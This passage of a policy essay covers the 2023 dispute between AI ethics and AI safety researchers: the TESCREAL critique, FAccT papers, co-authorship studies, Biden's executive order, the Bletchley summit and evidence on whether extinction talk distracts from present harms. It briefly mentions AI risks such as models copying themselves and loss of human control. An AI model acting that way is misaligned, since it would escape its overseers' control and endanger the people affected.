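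Gebru and Torres can reply that they were asking what drives the race to AGI, and history is relevant to that. They also maintain that the old prejudices persist in the present movement and show up in products that harm marginalised groups. Both replies are fair, but neither bears on whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Answering that question requires examining arguments such as Bengio's.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object on different grounds in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. The programme notes for their appearance on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) contrast "bourgeois futurism" with a possible alternative. If a left-wing futurism is possible, hoping for a technologically transformed humanity does not commit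 anyone to the politics of Silicon Valley billionaires.

The members of the supposed bundle also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to the deaths of people whom AI could have saved. Torres answers that they want the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think catastrophe is. Brennan accepts part of this, comparing the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it.

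That complaint is especially strong on policy. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On this question, the one that matters most to a legislator, Torres is close to Yudkowsky and far from Andreessen. The TESCREAL label, which groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen and leaves Torres out, may help explain how people came to their views, but it is a poor guide to which policies they will support.

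But Brennan goes too far in the other direction by concluding that the dispute is entirely about which utopia to want. Torres has called in some writing for an end to economic growth or a halt to technological innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But developers could follow the paper's advice to build systems for defined tasks without ending growth or halting innovation. Brennan deals mostly with Torres, who has written much more on the subject than Gebru has.

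Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the hardest cases for the theory to explain. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that neither had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She attributed Bengio's change of mind to talking with Max Tegmark, and linked Hinton to the movement through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She also wondered whether scientists like to feel important. Even if she was right about all of this, it would not refute their reasons, and Bengio's calculation did not rely on longtermism. Gebru and Torres make a more careful claim in their paper. According to Jaiswal, they acknowledge that not everyone associated with building AGI subscribes to these worldviews, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race. This preserves their historical argument, but it means that a person's ideology can't simply be inferred from their fear of extinction.

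Later scholars have not settled the matter. Jaiswal thinks the range of sources allows Gebru and Torres to draw the link with eugenics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite Gebru and Torres's paper as an example of "radical confrontation", their term for work that tries to discredit the other side. They see some value in confrontation because it can expose whose evidence counts and how money shapes research. They also warn against assuming that safety researchers are all committed longtermists, and they leave open whether longtermism and transhumanism helped cause the divide.

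### Common ground in Chicago

Torres's long article on the acronym came out on the last day of FAccT 2023, which ran from 12 to 15 June in Chicago. Some of the work there crossed the line between the communities. Alan Chan, who later co-wrote the reply to the distraction argument with Brauner, presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* with a large group of co-authors. They identified four features that make a system more of an agent:

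- Its designers specify a goal but not how to reach it.
- It affects the world without a person acting in between.
- It behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.
- It plans over long periods.

Chan and his co-authors argued that such systems could cause delayed harms across whole societies, often to people already marginalised. Safety researchers had been writing about goal-directed machines for years, but this paper used the vocabulary of fairness research. Chan and his colleagues also answered Gebru's complaint that talk of autonomous AI excuses its makers, insisting that recognising a system's agency does not reduce human responsibility for what it does.

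Irene Solaiman's paper on releasing generative AI, at the same conference, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Closed release makes misuse harder but concentrates power in the developer, while open release does the reverse. Solaiman showed that the choice of access level affects both the concentration of power, which AI ethics researchers tend to worry about more, and misuse, which safety researchers tend to worry about more.

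The conference's executive committee also published a short Statement on AI Harms and Policy. FAccT's leaders at the time included Alexandra Chouldechova, who had worked out the arithmetic of unequal error rates, and Seth Lazar, a critic of the extinction statement. The committee wrote that the field had long anticipated the harms of AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", from biased algorithms that deny people health care to language models that make manipulation worse. It asked policymakers to use the tools researchers already had for designing, auditing and resisting such systems. The statement does not mention extinction or a pause.

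More than 250 people signed, including Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji, as well as Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on AI policy in the White House. Researchers known for work on existential risk also signed, such as Andrew Critch, David Krueger, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chan and Krueger had signed the extinction statement as well.

Signing was easy for the safety researchers because nobody had to say which danger should come first. Still, their signatures are evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who worry about extinction have no interest in policy on present harms. The two statements were compatible, and at least a few people signed both within weeks.

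### Two measurements of the divide

A few joint signatures are weak evidence of how researchers normally work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by their combined papers, and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

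Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. The figure is easy to misread because it appears to exclude mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the two sides, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the main result without counting any links to mixed authors.

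So the finding is about specialists, and for them it is substantial. If they chose co-authors regardless of field, only about half of their co-authorships would be within their own field. But a typical author with two or more papers has used the vocabulary of both fields.

Other results in the study suggest a narrower gap than Roytburg and Miller describe. They measured what share of pairs of researchers a chain of up to five co-authorships could connect. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one ethics and one safety researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, who were therefore less connected to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths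 between the two sides. With random labels the share was 52.9%, so most of this dependence is a feature of the network as a whole.

The labels have weaknesses too. "Interpretability" is on the safety list, though ethics researchers also study how to explain automated decisions. The study excludes preprints, where much safety research first appears. People can also read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

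Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers contain. They gathered 3,555, roughly half from each field. The ethics papers came from FAccT and a sister conference, and the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores gave four groups, leaving out 19 papers with no full text online:

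| Group | Papers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total | Little or no discussion of the other field's positions |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | Connect the two fields' concerns without engaging the other's arguments |
| Critical bridging | 59 | Engage with the other field and build on shared problems |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Engage with the other field mainly to reject its framing |

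The 95.4% figure measures silence, which has many causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores do not measure motive. Someone who proves a theorem about fair lending, for example, has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI. Without a comparison between two other neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether the figure is unusually high.

Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacked the other side, so the quarrel of 2023 was not typical of the research literature. Much of the quarrel took place in newspapers and on social media, which the study does not cover. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

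These small groups depend on uncertain judgements. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't independently confirm the model's judgements. The researchers also favour bridging the two communities, and Kasirzadeh signed the Chicago statement.

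The most common concern among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group is what evidence could justify a claim that a system is safe. About three-quarters of them, in both fields, discuss it. Ethics researchers in this group point out that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have a similar worry that a tool that seems to detect whether a model believes what it says may only have learned to spot the word "not".

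## The executive order, the Bletchley summit and the test of the distraction argument

In 2023, ethics advocates in Washington based their requests on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. It set five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to services. Such systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination and protect privacy. People should know when a system is in use and why it reached its decision, and they should be able to turn to a human instead. The principles were not binding. When the administration announced in July 2023 that it was drafting an executive order on AI, advocates tried to get the principles into it as rules.

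### The letters to the White House

One coalition wrote to President Biden twice with nearly the same request. Nine groups, including the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed the first letter on 3 August. The Center for American Progress's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public* summarises the first letter, and The Hill's *Civil society groups urge White House* also covers it. The second letter, dated 5 September, has more than 60 signatories.

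In the September letter, the Center for American Progress (2023) and its partners asked Biden to make the AI Bill of Rights binding on every federal agency, contractor and recipient of federal grants, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and comply within a year. The groups wrote that just including the AI Bill of Rights in guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, would not be enough.

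Five groups, including Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, sent a more technical letter on 7 August. In Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), they asked for rules requiring companies to test their systems regularly for discrimination and search for less discriminatory alternatives. The second request relies on research showing that developers can usually build several models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people.

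Suppose an employer has 1,000 qualified applicants, 200 of them women, and two hiring models that each wrongly reject 100 people. The first model rejects 40 women and 60 men, or 20% of the women and 7.5% of the men. The second rejects 20 women and 80 men, which is 10% of each. The employer can choose the second without losing accuracy. Chouldechova showed that a model can't treat groups equally on every measure at once when base rates differ, but the first model a company builds may have a larger gap between groups than it needs to.

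The five groups also wanted a new office in the Justice Department to test algorithms for discrimination, much as federal investigators have long sent undercover testers to landlords.

In a letter dated 11 October from Senator Markey's office (2023), sixteen members of Congress cited *Gender Shades* and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. They proposed that an independent assessor examine an algorithm before any agency bought a service that used it. They wanted the same conditions for state and local governments that take federal money.

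Two people in particular linked this campaign to the government. Alondra Nelson had led the work on the AI Bill of Rights as acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. By the autumn of 2023 she was advising the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which signed both coalition letters. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, and the members of Congress cited an article he had written in July. Both had signed the FAccT statement in June. The advocates were partly asking the administration to enforce the AI Bill of Rights, which their own colleagues had written while working there.

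### What Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October. It gave OMB 150 days to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include practices "derived from" the AI Bill of Rights, such as assessing and reducing discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and giving them human review of adverse decisions.

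A separate section on civil rights mostly dealt with how officials should apply existing law. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department had to do the same for tenant screening. The health department had to publish a plan for algorithms in public benefits, covering wrongful denials and appeals to human reviewers.

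| What advocates requested | What the order contained |
|---|---|
| AI Bill of Rights binding on agencies, contractors and grant recipients | OMB guidance for agencies, partly based on it |
| No exemption for law enforcement or national security | National security systems exempt; a Justice Department report on AI in criminal justice |
| Rules making companies test for discrimination | Housing finance and consumer finance regulators "encouraged to consider" requiring checks for bias |
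| A search for less discriminatory models | No such duty in the sections on civil rights or federal use |
| A testing office in the Justice Department | A meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices |

Advocates therefore won rules for federal agencies, but by the route that the September coalition had called insufficient. They got least on policing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order but said it did not do enough about harmful uses such as discriminatory facial recognition. The order's rules for federal agencies would not have applied in Woodruff's case, because Detroit's police are not a federal agency. The conditions on federal grants that the coalition had requested might have applied.

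Biden did place new duties on AI companies, but these concerned dangerous capabilities. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters, able to perform 10^20 operations per second, also had to report them. Such a cluster would reach the main threshold in:

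10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed

The first reports had to cover tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. The list did not include discrimination. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before release. He exaggerated, because the reporting rules gave the government no power to block a release.

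This difference had partly legal causes, so it does not prove that the safety community had won. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, and had no similar power to impose new discrimination rules on private companies. Those rules would have had to come from Congress or the regulators. Companies also already had to obey civil rights law, whereas almost no law dealt with models that might copy themselves.

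### How much influence the advocates had

The AI Bill of Rights influenced the executive order, which names it as a source. Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and their colleagues shaped federal policy by writing that document while they worked in government. An article in The Conversation also links the document to the order, but notes that much of the order is about safety.

It is much harder to show that the letters of 2023 changed anything. The administration had promised OMB guidance in May, three months before the first coalition letter. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) dates the draft's publication to 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so officials must have written most of it earlier. At the signing, Biden thanked civil rights leaders for their help. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights'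 *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*, its president, Maya Wiley, was "gratified" that the administration had taken the community's concerns seriously, though she and Biden both had reasons to be generous.

The requests in Upturn's letter are a better test because they were specific. The order's civil rights section omits two of the most distinctive ones, the search for less discriminatory models and the Justice Department office. The letters may still have helped officials who already wanted civil rights provisions in the order, or stopped others from cutting them.

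Advocates who commented afterwards were fairly positive. Charlton McIlwain, a media scholar at New York University, wrote in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) that the mandates to investigate and prosecute gave the order "some teeth". Venkatasubramanian praised the order's measures against the concentration of power in the technology industry, one of the harms Gebru and her co-authors had complained about in March.

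OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a list of their AI uses, and apply the minimum practices to any that affected rights or safety, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The ACLU warned that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information might undermine the guidance, and that the guidance did not cover state agencies, even those that received federal funds.

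### The summit at Bletchley Park

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers focused mainly on deliberate misuse and loss of control of "frontier AI", their term for the most capable general-purpose models. The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged bias, discrimination and misinformation, but the government thought existing international processes and national policy could deal with them better.

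Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter of protest to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes them calling the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wrote about people being fired by an algorithm, or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. The organisers included the Trades Union Congress, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

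The complaint about exclusion was partly right. The attendee list for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the AI Now Institute itself, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, along with the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. It includes no trade unions, although the summit was introduced as a discussion of a technology that would change how people work.

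On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) made the advocates' case in a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She began by accepting that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and that these threats "demand global action". She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father in prison after a biased facial recognition match. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for that person or family. She argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

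Harris used "existential" in a different sense from the signatories of the extinction statement. A false match can ruin one family's life, but knowing that does not help a government decide how to divide spending between preventing false matches and preventing a pandemic. The speech was more effective as an argument about whose harms belong on the agenda, and it directly challenged the scope her hosts had chosen.

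Some of the summit's discussion went beyond that scope. Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks, including one on AI's effects on society. Participants in that roundtable called those effects an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models did not present an existential risk, but that nobody could rule one out for future models.

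Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy need to be addressed, and called these issues "critically important". They also warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed on an agenda of shared research, risk-based policies, safety tests and future summits. The declaration has no comparable agenda for bias or rights, but the countries welcomed work on those issues elsewhere.

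### Testing the distraction argument

Worry about frontier models was the reason for holding the Bletchley summit. Without that worry, there would probably have been no summit at all, rather than one about discrimination. The summit had about 100 places and lasted two days, so time spent on loss of control could not be spent on predictive policing, but it is still weaker evidence than it seems of the distraction that critics had warned about.

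*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates three questions that the distraction argument tends to treat as one: whether the supposed effect, such as more hype and investment, has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms. On the second question, the paper offers a simpler explanation for the hype, in which ChatGPT attracted investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry.

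The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

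Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines worked as intended, raising the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen compared with the control group. The changes were:

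| Rating of immediate risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the one result that fits the distraction argument, just missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, though that experiment had no British participants. All groups there also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

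This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias, but it has limits even as a study of opinion. Participants answered after reading only five items, and by 2024 the control group had presumably seen plenty of news about extinction. On the main measures, participants also did not have to choose between the two dangers. A person can rate both as very serious, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them.

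Unlike readers' ratings, legislators' time and research budgets are limited, and they also depend on lobbying, expertise and who gets invited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore leaves open whether institutions are distracted. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since the result concerns individual readers and the argument concerns institutions.

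Grunewald (2023) looked beyond opinion to attention and policy, and reached the conclusion that gives the essay its title, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work on extinction risk and would like this conclusion to be true. It was also published in December 2023, too early to see slower effects, such as changes in what young researchers choose to study.

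The events of that autumn mostly support Grunewald, at least for the United States. The executive order that required developers to report on dangerous models also contained a long section on civil rights. In London, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and the prevention of discrimination. Present harms were clearly still getting some money and attention. Without the talk of extinction, they might have received more, or less if Bengio was right that the publicity sped up regulation in general. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a strong claim in either direction is hard to defend.

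### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation removed the basis for both the reporting duties for large models and the civil rights provisions. Another White House order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

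In April 2025, OMB replaced its guidance on federal use of AI with memo M-25-21. The memo kept several of the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, monitoring and a way to appeal, but dropped the separate requirement to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The same month, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Those rules matter a great deal for algorithms because there is rarely evidence that anyone meant a model to be biased. Neither change repealed the civil rights statutes passed by Congress.

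By contrast, federal oversight of frontier models returned. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, which goes further than Biden's reporting rules did. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it covered discrimination.
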